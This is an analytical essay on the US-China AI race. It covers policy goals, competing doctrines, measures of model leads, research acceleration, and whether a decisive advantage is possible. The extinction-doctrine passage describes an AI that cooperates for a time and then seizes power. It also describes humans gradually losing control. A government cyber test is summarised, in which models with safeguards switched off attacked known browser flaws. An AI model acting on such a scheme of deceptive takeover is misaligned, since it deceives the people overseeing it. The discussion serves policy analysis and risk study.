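# What winning an AI race would mean: measures of success, and the good and bad futures they can lead to

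## Who is competing in AI and what each says it wants

The "AI race" is the competition among countries and companies to build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI), software that can write, program, diagnose and do a growing range of other work that once required a trained person. In most accounts, the main competitors are the United States and China. Politicians and executives often talk about leading, catching up and falling behind, but they seldom say what would count as winning.

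US President Donald Trump has said several times that the US leads in AI. In August 2026 he told business leaders at the White House that the US was "way ahead of number two", meaning China (IANS, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). In September he told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep that lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). By November, according to the Egyptian outlet El Watan News (2026), he was saying that whoever wins this race wins everything.

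Nobody can check these statements as they stand. A country can have the best models but few users, or many users but no chip industry. "America" could mean the federal government, a handful of west coast companies, or the whole population, and what benefits one doesn't always benefit the others. "Winning" also implies that the contest will end, which some analysts doubt. By contrast, anyone can check the claim that people live longer in Japan than in the US, because it's clear which quantity to look up.

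### The contestants

An AI service depends on a technology stack, the layers from chips through data centres and models to the applications people use. The US and China are the two countries with strong firms at every layer. Smaller countries such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Singapore cannot match either country in building models, but they compete through heavy use of AI by their people and businesses, which by some measures counts for more than building models.

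Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most other AI firms want. These chips supply compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta use compute to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their best-known Chinese rivals include Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models, and Moonshot, a start-up that released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026.

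Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that most top American models remain closed, so customers pay for access. Many Chinese firms release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. The American firms earn far more, while the Chinese firms attract cost-conscious developers, including American ones. The home-rental company Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on the Chinese model Qwen for its customer-service agent.

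That example shows why a firm's success is a poor measure of its country's. When Airbnb, an American company, saves money by using a Chinese model, it also raises Alibaba's standing. Nvidia gains from selling chips to a Chinese laboratory, but many in Washington count the sale as a loss for the US. A commentary in Fortune (2026) went further and asked whether the real contest is now between open and closed models, with Chinese and American firms on both sides.

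### What the two governments want

The American government says its aim is dominance. On 23 July 2025 it released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarises the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and security. The plan opens with a comparison to the space race, which the US "won" (quoted in Asia Times). On its *AI Action Plan* web page, the government gives a reason for wanting to win: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards".

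The size of a country's AI ecosystem is only one measure of winning. In its summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, the US government says it also wants the most powerful AI systems in the world, the most creative uses of them, and foreign adoption of American systems, hardware and standards. A country could achieve any one of these without the others. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has defined winning more narrowly, as a large share of world use. The government also says in its summary that victory will bring human flourishing, but doesn't say how to measure that or how dominance would produce it.

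The White House still uses this vocabulary. In December 2026 Trump broke ground on a factory expansion in Arizona, which the White House announced as *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). The factory belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, so the expansion shows American dominance only if location matters more than ownership. The White House website also lists "Lead the World in SI" among the administration's top priorities. SI is short for superintelligence, which strictly means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. But the White House now uses the word for AI in general, as Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, so an official statement that mentions superintelligence doesn't imply that anyone has built it.

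China's central government has set targets for diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known in English as the "AI Plus" plan. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. It aims for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

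These figures look more precise than "dominance", but whoever measures them will still have to decide much of what counts. The State Council did not specify whether the 70% refers to people, households, firms or devices. Its list of smart devices includes phones, computers, connected cars, household appliances and wearables, so people routinely replacing old phones could raise the figure considerably without much change in how anyone works.

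Chan told Congress that Beijing's goals for AI differ sharply from Washington's. He said Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He added that the US would hold the decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered.

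China's State Council calls AI an "international public good" in its foreign policy. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, developed the idea in Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026). Xiao calls "who is winning" an incomplete question and would judge AI by whether it narrows the gap between rich and poor countries, strengthens international security and spreads its benefits widely. Those are serious tests, but they make Chinese policy look good, and Xiao wrote the article for a think tank backed by the state newspaper China Daily. China also competes hard at the layers of the AI stack where it is weak, and its government is trying to build nearly every major part of the chip supply chain at home. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

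### What the firms want

OpenAI's 2018 charter says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects several more recent statements about what companies intend to build. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company knew how to build AGI and was turning its aim towards superintelligence. Meta set up a laboratory to pursue superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective, which fits poorly with the priorities Chan attributes to Beijing and suggests that a government and its largest firms can be competing for different things.

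Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that firms with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that firms in democracies must have better models than firms in China. In September 2026 he also called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and ABC News reported that Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

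Some people in Chinese laboratories see Anthropic's lead as the danger. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, a Chinese firm known for cheap open-weight models. Liu, writing for himself and not for DeepSeek, describes two extreme futures, one in which AI raises everyone's standard of living and one in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to prevent the second, and wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap. He and Amodei both say they are racing for the public good, and each sees a victory by the other's side as a threat to it.

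### Five races between the same two countries

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Jim Mitre, of the research organisation RAND, argued in a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *The Real AI Race*, that it is inaccurate to describe AI competition as a single race. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they count at least five races between the US and China.

| Race | What is at stake | The American position, as Kahl and Mitre saw it |
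|---|---|---|
| To innovate | Reaching AGI first | A narrow and fragile lead, with the top Chinese models only months behind |
| To bring AI into national security | Military and intelligence advantage | Slow procurement and no early access to new models; China can turn commercial technology into military capability faster |
| To bring AI into the economy | Productivity | Strong in software, behind China in manufacturing and industrial robots |
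| To build the world's technology stack | Influence over infrastructure and standards abroad | A focus on wealthy partners, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America open to Chinese suppliers |
| To the bottom | Nothing worth having: rivals cut corners on safety | Both countries face the temptation |

The list splits one vague claim into several that people can debate separately. A country can be ahead in the laboratory but behind on the factory floor, and Kahl and Mitre warn that the US could win the race to the frontier and lose the wider contest. Unlike the other four races, the race to the bottom is one that both countries would do better to stay out of, because the leader is the country that has taken the greatest risks with misuse, accidental escalation or loss of control over its own systems. Kahl and Mitre argue mostly from examples and offer no common measure, so their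 ratings are informed judgements from 2025, and parts of them may already be out of date.

### Three expectations, three prizes

How much any of these races matters depends on what AI turns out to do. Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' public statements on that question into three "doctrines", each implying a different prize.

Believers in the dominance doctrine expect one competitor to end up with overwhelming power over all the others. They argue that AI systems will at some point do most of the research that improves AI, so progress will no longer wait for human researchers. A developer with a small lead would then improve faster than its rivals, and the gap would widen. The leader would use its systems to develop coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. It would then have a decisive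 strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. On this view, a lead of a few months could decide who gains that power. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" fits this doctrine.

The extinction doctrine shares most of that timetable, but its adherents reject the premise that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it. They describe several routes to disaster, such as a system that cooperates for a time and then suddenly seizes power, or people gradually handing over economic, political and social functions until they can no longer take them back. Humanity would then die out or permanently lose power, whichever country built the system, so on this view there is no benefit in being first. If anything is worth competing for, they think it is a way to keep control, or an agreement to wait until somebody has found one.

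Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks and do them faster and more cheaply. They do not expect it to give one state a weapon the others cannot counter, or to end civilisation. They expect people to stay in the economy, if only as consumers and owners of capital. Their views range from great optimism to deep worry about unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. In their view, the prize is faster growth and better science, which many countries can enjoy at once. The AI Plus plan makes most sense given these expectations.

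Two people can therefore agree on every fact about chips and models and still disagree about whether the US is winning. A six-month lead for the best US laboratory outweighs almost any number of Chinese robots if the dominance doctrine is right, but the robots may matter more if the replacement doctrine is right. Amadori and colleagues classify these views without testing them, and they acknowledge that the boundaries between them are blurry and that many experts hedge. Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, also founded ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but the paper's descriptions of the rival doctrines are fair enough to use.

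### How talk of a race feeds the race

The idea of a race is also useful to people who want money or new powers. Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder studied this by looking at how people responded to R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 performed nearly as well as American models while apparently using a small fraction of the compute. Liu and Widder compared texts from the US government and Chinese state media with discussions on the American forum Reddit and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu.

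Liu and Widder found that four groups told different stories about the hardware behind DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had trained the model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia built to reduced specifications to sell in China under US export controls. American officials took R1's success as evidence that the controls had gaps and needed tightening. Xinhuanet, a Chinese state news site, took it as proof that the controls had failed and that Chinese firms innovate under pressure. Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Engineers on Zhihu cheered, but pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

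Liu and Widder argue from this that officials and companies use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions. People then cite these as proof that a race is under way, which leads to more such claims. Liu and Widder's clearest example is data centres. The belief that better AI needs ever more compute leads people to fund data centres, and they then cite the data centres as evidence for that belief. An efficient model such as R1 might have weakened the belief, but American officials concluded instead that the country had to build faster.

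The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "must win the AI war". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, presents the advertisement as part of a long effort by AI companies to promote a story that serves them. The story has also been used to support different policies. American officials cite the race as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, and in May 2025, according to Foreign Affairs, Sacks cited it to justify exporting them to the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

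Liu and Widder go too far if they mean that the race exists only in how people talk about it. They studied talk about one model, the users of two websites don't represent two nations, and people who profit from a story may still be telling a true one. The DeepSeek researcher whose post Zhang translated expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within months. He keeps working because other companies would carry on without him: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." That is a race in the ordinary sense, even if belief in it helps keep it going. Their argument does establish that a large AI budget shows only that somebody believed in the race, or found it convenient to say so, and not who is ahead.

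### Relative and absolute measures

Rivalry is unavoidable when success is measured in relative terms, such as market share, because one side can gain only if another loses, but all sides can gain at once on an absolute measure such as life expectancy.

Suppose that only two countries sell AI services. In the first year country A sells $60 billion worth and country B sells $40 billion, which gives A 60% of the market. Five years later each sells $150 billion. A newspaper could fairly report that A has lost its lead, because its share has fallen to 50%, although its sales are two and a half times what they were. Suppose also that AI has helped doctors raise life expectancy from 78 to 80 in both countries. By that measure both have gained, neither at the other's expense.

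A company can also win on market share while its sales fall. If A's sales fall to $45 billion and B's drop to $15 billion, A's share rises to 75%.

Dominance and being first are relative goals, because they depend on how other countries do. The adoption targets in the AI Plus plan are absolute, since every country could pass 90%, although the State Council also wants China to "take the lead" in getting there. Any absolute measure can be turned into a ranking this way. If countries are ranked by life expectancy, for example, one can appear to be losing even when its people live longer than ever.

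### Questions for any claim of victory

A person who claims that some country or company is winning should be able to answer five questions.

1. Who is ahead, and of whom? The answer may be a government, a firm, a country's whole population, or the makers of open-weight models everywhere.

2. For what prize? Permanent military supremacy, a bigger economy and survival call for different strategies, and a lead towards one may be worthless for another.

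3. By which measure? Analysts count tokens, the units of text that models read and write, to gauge usage. They add up capital spending, the money that firms put into lasting assets such as data centres and chips. They also estimate consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Each can put a different contestant in front.

4. Over what period? A lead this month reveals little about a society's trajectory, its long-run course as the technology develops, including where it ends up. The period matters most where there is a risk of lock-in, a state of affairs, good or bad, that later generations cannot undo.

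5. For whose good? The winner's citizens might end up in a utopia, a society in which practically everyone lives very well, or in a dystopia, in which most people live badly or under oppression.

One could claim that the best American model outscored the best Chinese model on a particular test in November 2026. This claim specifies the competitors, the measure and the date, and anyone with the scores can check it. But it leaves out the prize and who would benefit from it.

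## Being first to the most capable AI, and whether there is a finish line

People who say that a country leads in AI usually mean that its best model beats its rival's best model. They express the lead as a difference in test scores or a delay in months, and both figures are easy to misread. Even a correct figure doesn't measure how much being ahead matters, which depends on whether a leader could ever get so far ahead that its rivals couldn't catch up.

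### What a lead of 2.7% means

The best-known estimate of the gap between the US and China comes from Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It estimates that in March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 2.7%. Lynch's summary for Stanford, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), reports this under the heading "The Lead Evaporates". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) describes the lead as "less than three percentage points".

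The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings using the Elo system, borrowed from chess. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and Dola-Seed had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of Dola-Seed's rating.

That last step is a mistake. Elo ratings carry information only in the difference between them, which predicts how often one model will beat the other:

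leader's share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 39 points, the power of ten comes to about 0.80, and 1/1.80 is about 0.56. Leaving ties aside, people would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56 of every 100 comparisons.

The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, which is a convention. If Arena took 1,000 points off every rating, the scores would be 503 and 464 and the lead would be 8.4%. If it added 1,000 points, the lead would be 1.6%. In both cases people would still prefer the American model 56 times in 100. Describing the lead in "percentage points" is also wrong, because neither score is a percentage.

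Winning 56 of 100 comparisons is a real but small lead. In February 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model by 5 points, a gap at which the leader would win about 51 of 100. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 174 points, enough to win about 73 of 100.

Arena also measures voters' taste as much as models' ability. Stanford HAI warns that voters may favour longer answers or a particular style, and that a model can rise in the rankings by adapting to the site. When two models both answer an easy question well, a vote between them is weak evidence of which would handle a hard one better.

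### Measuring the lag in months

A more useful measure is the lag in months, meaning how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best model today. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calculated this lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that it tested in April 2026. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks. V4 Pro came out about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months, GPT-5's approximate age at the time.

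CAISI's scale resembles Arena's, but its ratings predict whether a model will solve a task, not whether people will like its answer. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so if V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

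DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, within three points of GPT-5.5, because the questions were too easy to separate the two. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train their models on public test questions, even by accident, but not on questions they have never seen. CAISI's results call for some caution because it is part of the US government, and the US is in the race, but it committed to its list of tests before it had the results.

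Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This roughly compares China with the US, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, though Chinese firms keep some strong models closed. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the two groups on 17 tests. The research organisation Epoch AI uses its own combined index of capability, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The most recent figure is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score.

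| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's results, as CAISI read them | The same, on DeepSeek's tests | About 2 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
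| Epoch AI | Open with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, in The Decoder | Open with closed models | 4–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 93 days |

The range is wide even for a single model. Three accurate findings from the same month put Moonshot's Kimi K3 ahead, far behind and three months behind. When Moonshot released the model in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages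 in the Chrome browser. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 gained it in none. By Raschka's count, K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights.

The choice of tests mattered again in October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 55 and ranked fourth on the old version of the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The firm then brought in harder tests, most of them private, and the same model scored 46. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12 without any change in the models.

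Raschka avoids that problem by using a second index from the same firm, which keeps one scale over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 368, and K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. By this method, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate made on release day makes the follower look unusually close. The method also leaves out unreleased models, which Raschka notes may have reached these scores earlier.

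### The argument that being first settles everything

A lead of three months, or even eight, would decide little in most industries, but believers in the dominance doctrine think AI is different. Their case goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom argued that the outcome depends mainly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this took days or weeks, one project would probably finish before any other had started, whereas many projects would keep pace with one another if it took decades.

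In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find the same reasoning in more recent calls for the US to race. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would "give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The argument depends on four premises.

1. AI systems take over most AI research, which then goes much faster.
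2. Whoever gets there first stays ahead for long enough to make use of the lead.
3. The leader can turn better AI into power over everyone else.
4. Rivals cannot copy the leader's systems, and cannot stop the leader by force or the threat of force.

If any of them is false, the leader may still grow rich or gain influence, but it cannot dominate its rivals permanently. The leader must also stay in control of its own systems, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast progress would make that harder.

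### What a six-month lead becomes

Some arithmetic shows why people worry about small leads. Suppose two laboratories progress at the same speed until 1 January, when the leader builds a system that makes its research five times faster. The follower builds the same system six months later. The table gives each laboratory's progress from the point at which research speeds up, in months of work at the old pace.

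| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 1 April | 15 | −3 | 18 |
| 1 July | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 January, a year later | 60 | 30 | 30 |

In half a year, the gap grows from 6 months of progress to 30. A 30-month gap would separate the best models of today, December 2026, from those of June 2024, when OpenAI had not yet released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

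On 1 July the follower builds the same system, and its research also speeds up fivefold. It then stops losing ground but does not catch up. The lag in calendar time has been the same throughout, because the follower is always where the leader was six months before. This holds however fast research becomes, provided the follower goes through the same steps at the same speed.

The steady lags in the previous table therefore don't refute the argument. China could stay three to eight months behind while AI came to progress far more in each month.

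The gap shrinks if research gets harder. Suppose the easy gains run out after 60 months' worth of progress, and work returns to its old pace. The leader reaches that point at the end of the first year and the follower reaches it six months later, when the gap is back to 6 months. The leader has then held more than its original advantage for 18 months, but the gap was 30 months for only six of them. With a three-month starting lead, roughly what Raschka measures, the gap would never exceed 15 months.

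### How far AI already speeds up AI research

AI already carries out a good deal of AI research, though a fivefold speed-up is still an assumption. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

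OpenAI published more detailed figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code for running finished models.

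A success rate of 46% does not make research 46% faster. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly, people would still have to do the other 54% at their own pace, so research could go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. At 69%, which would take another rise as large as the one since March, the limit would be 3.2. A fivefold speed-up would need AI to do 80% of the work. Automating the last tasks that people still do therefore adds the most speed, so research could speed up suddenly even if the success rate rises gradually.

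This calculation leaves out the extra experiments that people would not have had time to run without agents. It also leaves out time spent waiting for compute, which has the opposite effect. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity, and its researchers still choose priorities and judge results. The company counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this number measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered.

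AI therefore already speeds up AI research, but the stronger claim, that people will no longer set the pace, is still a forecast. The doubling of a success rate in seven months makes that forecast more plausible than it was at the start of 2026, but the 25% success rate on complex code shows that there is still much work agents cannot take over.

### Whether a lead would last

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson reject the idea of a lasting lead. They argue that knowledge about AI spreads so readily that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

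Their most telling example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but it did show that a model does better if it spends more compute on thinking before it answers. Researchers elsewhere had suspected this, and could now put their effort into a method they knew worked. DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach, four months later.

Rivals can also learn from a model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

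Most of these leaks depend on the leader publishing a paper or selling a product. A laboratory that believed it was close to a decisive advantage could choose to do neither and use its best system only for internal research. Competitors would then have no outputs to distil and no proof that the method worked. The record since 2017 comes from firms that wanted customers and credit, so it is weaker evidence about a firm or government that wanted secrecy.

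A leader that kept its model secret could still have it stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, where a developer at the top level can withstand the best-funded operations by states. Most experts place AI companies at level two or three, and the companies could not reach four or five with a few months of quick fixes. In the worked example, a follower that stole the leader's model on 1 July would immediately erase the 30-month gap. The follower might then fall behind again, because automated research needs compute as well as a good model, and a follower with a fifth of the leader's chips could run only about a fifth as many copies.

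Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies spread slowly. For decades, only a few countries or firms have been able to build stealth aircraft, or the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Those leads depend on factories, capital and skills that people learn on the job and cannot write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and researchers who change employers. Whether they are right depends on what holds developers back. If it is a lack of ideas, followers will keep catching up within months, but if it is a lack of chips, a lead in AI could last as long as the lead in making them.

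They also reply to the argument from self-improving AI. They say that technologies usually give diminishing returns, and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will become the limits, some of which favour China. That is a good reason to doubt that a speed-up would last long. They also say that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves, but this doesn't follow. In the worked example, the follower gets the same speed-up and stays 30 months of progress behind. It catches up only if research gets harder or the leader's work leaks.

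### Turning a lead into power

Even a large lead in AI does not by itself give a country power over others. The US was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use those four years to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would be enough for one country to dominate another. A country with very advanced AI might dominate one that had only the AI of 2025, but not one whose AI was a step or two behind. In their example, a country at capability level 30 might need its rival to be stuck at level 15, not 29. They also cite Ding and Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that armies gain from them slowly. Countries would still have to manufacture the drones and missiles, and robots that could do it quickly are developing more slowly than software.

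A defender of the argument could point to cyberattack as an exception, since software needs no factory. In the Kimi K3 tests, a model about three months behind overall managed none of the 41 full takeovers, while the best American models averaged 20. If some military capabilities arrive all at once like this, even a short lead could briefly give one side a capability the other lacks. But the tests involved known flaws in one program, and attacking a state's armed forces would be far harder.

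A leader would also have to deal with nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems, like those of the US and Russia, are not connected to networks and would be hard to disable by cyberattack. If so, China could still threaten devastating retaliation however good American AI became. A country that saw a rival about to make its deterrent useless might also strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage, and possibly missile attacks on data centres, if one side seemed about to pull far ahead. They discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to make that threat a deterrence policy, under which states would disable any project aimed at superintelligence. A leader that convincingly claimed to be near a decisive advantage would therefore give its rivals more reason to attack before it gained one.

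None of this rules out a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves warn that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles, which would let one side destroy the other's nuclear forces before the other could retaliate. They present this as a danger of racing, but a power seeking dominance would need the same ability. Anyone who thinks the danger is serious therefore also has to give a decisive advantage some probability.

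How much the doubts weaken the case for racing depends on what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give illustrative payoffs in which racing alone is worth 3, the same as mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if its rival races, a country gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. On these payoffs alone, racing is still slightly better, because it never does worse than holding back and sometimes does better. Their conclusion therefore depends on a further claim, that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They support this claim with evidence that in 2025 China was not racing to AGI.

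### Whether the race has a finish line

The US government compares AI with the space race, which had an unusually clear finish. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth by the end of the decade. Anyone could tell whether that had happened, and it did in July 1969. The Soviet Union never landed anyone there, and the US stopped going after 1972.

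Kennedy chose the Moon landing as the finish line after the Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite, in 1957, and the first person into space, in April 1961. If either of those had been the agreed goal, the Soviet Union would have won. The Moon landing brought the US prestige but no power to keep others out of space, and the two countries went on competing in rockets and satellites.

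Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line, because military AI is a continuing build-up of capabilities, each of which other countries will copy. The only lasting victory would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission. They say that officials who mean this by "winning" should tell the public. They think a lead is still worth having, but only as it is in any other industry, and that governments should weigh its benefits against the drawbacks of getting it.

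Colin Kahl, who wrote the earlier list of five races with Jim Mitre, objects in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* to treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor", as he says the US government does. He argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance in technology.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the definition of a race. A race needs a clearly defined goal state, and they observe that "there is no GDP race", although every country would like a larger economy. The only such goal they can find in AI is a decisive strategic advantage. If AI cannot provide one, the losers remain free and may catch up in time, so the competition is not a race.

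Despite their titles, the two papers agree that the AI race has a finish line only if somebody can use AI to dominate everyone else permanently, and that reaching it would mean doing so. A person who says America must win the race, but doesn't want it to subdue China permanently, is therefore describing a race with no finish line.

There is no agreed test for AGI, though many executives speak of it as a more peaceful finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require an AGI to equal the most competent humans in every kind of mental work, while looser definitions require only that it match people at nearly all of it. Two firms using these two definitions could announce AGI years apart. Even with an agreed test, the first firm to pass would have no reason to stop, and if recent lags held, others would pass the test within months. The first firm also wouldn't automatically win the market, because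 customers can switch models easily.

A decisive advantage may be possible, because research is speeding up and nobody knows where that will end. It is still the least certain of the prizes, since it requires all four premises to hold. The speed-up has begun, but a long-lasting lead would need secrecy and security that AI companies don't have, and rivals with nuclear weapons have ways to resist. Even without a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months is worth something in sales and perhaps in cyber operations, though the leader has to keep working to stay ahead.

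### Who leads on capability now

The US leads among nations. In December 2026 the best Chinese model that Raschka ranks is about three months behind the best American one. The true gap is probably wider, because the private tests of spring 2026 showed lags of eight months or more and American laboratories may be holding back stronger models. China leads in the narrower category of open-weight models, where Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

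Among firms, Anthropic and OpenAI share the lead, with Google close behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Intelligence Index with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. It is also the most expensive of the 73 models compared, at $26.54 per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, about three points behind, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third with 60. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 topped the index's new version at its launch on 27 October but was fourth by 17 November.

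OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra comes first on other tests. It beats Fable 5.2 at scientific research tasks, building interactive 3D scenes and planning for robots. It also came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who built GDPx, nevertheless judge Astra bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). A firm choosing a model to write its code and a laboratory choosing one to run its experiments could reasonably disagree about which is most capable.

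## Measuring market share

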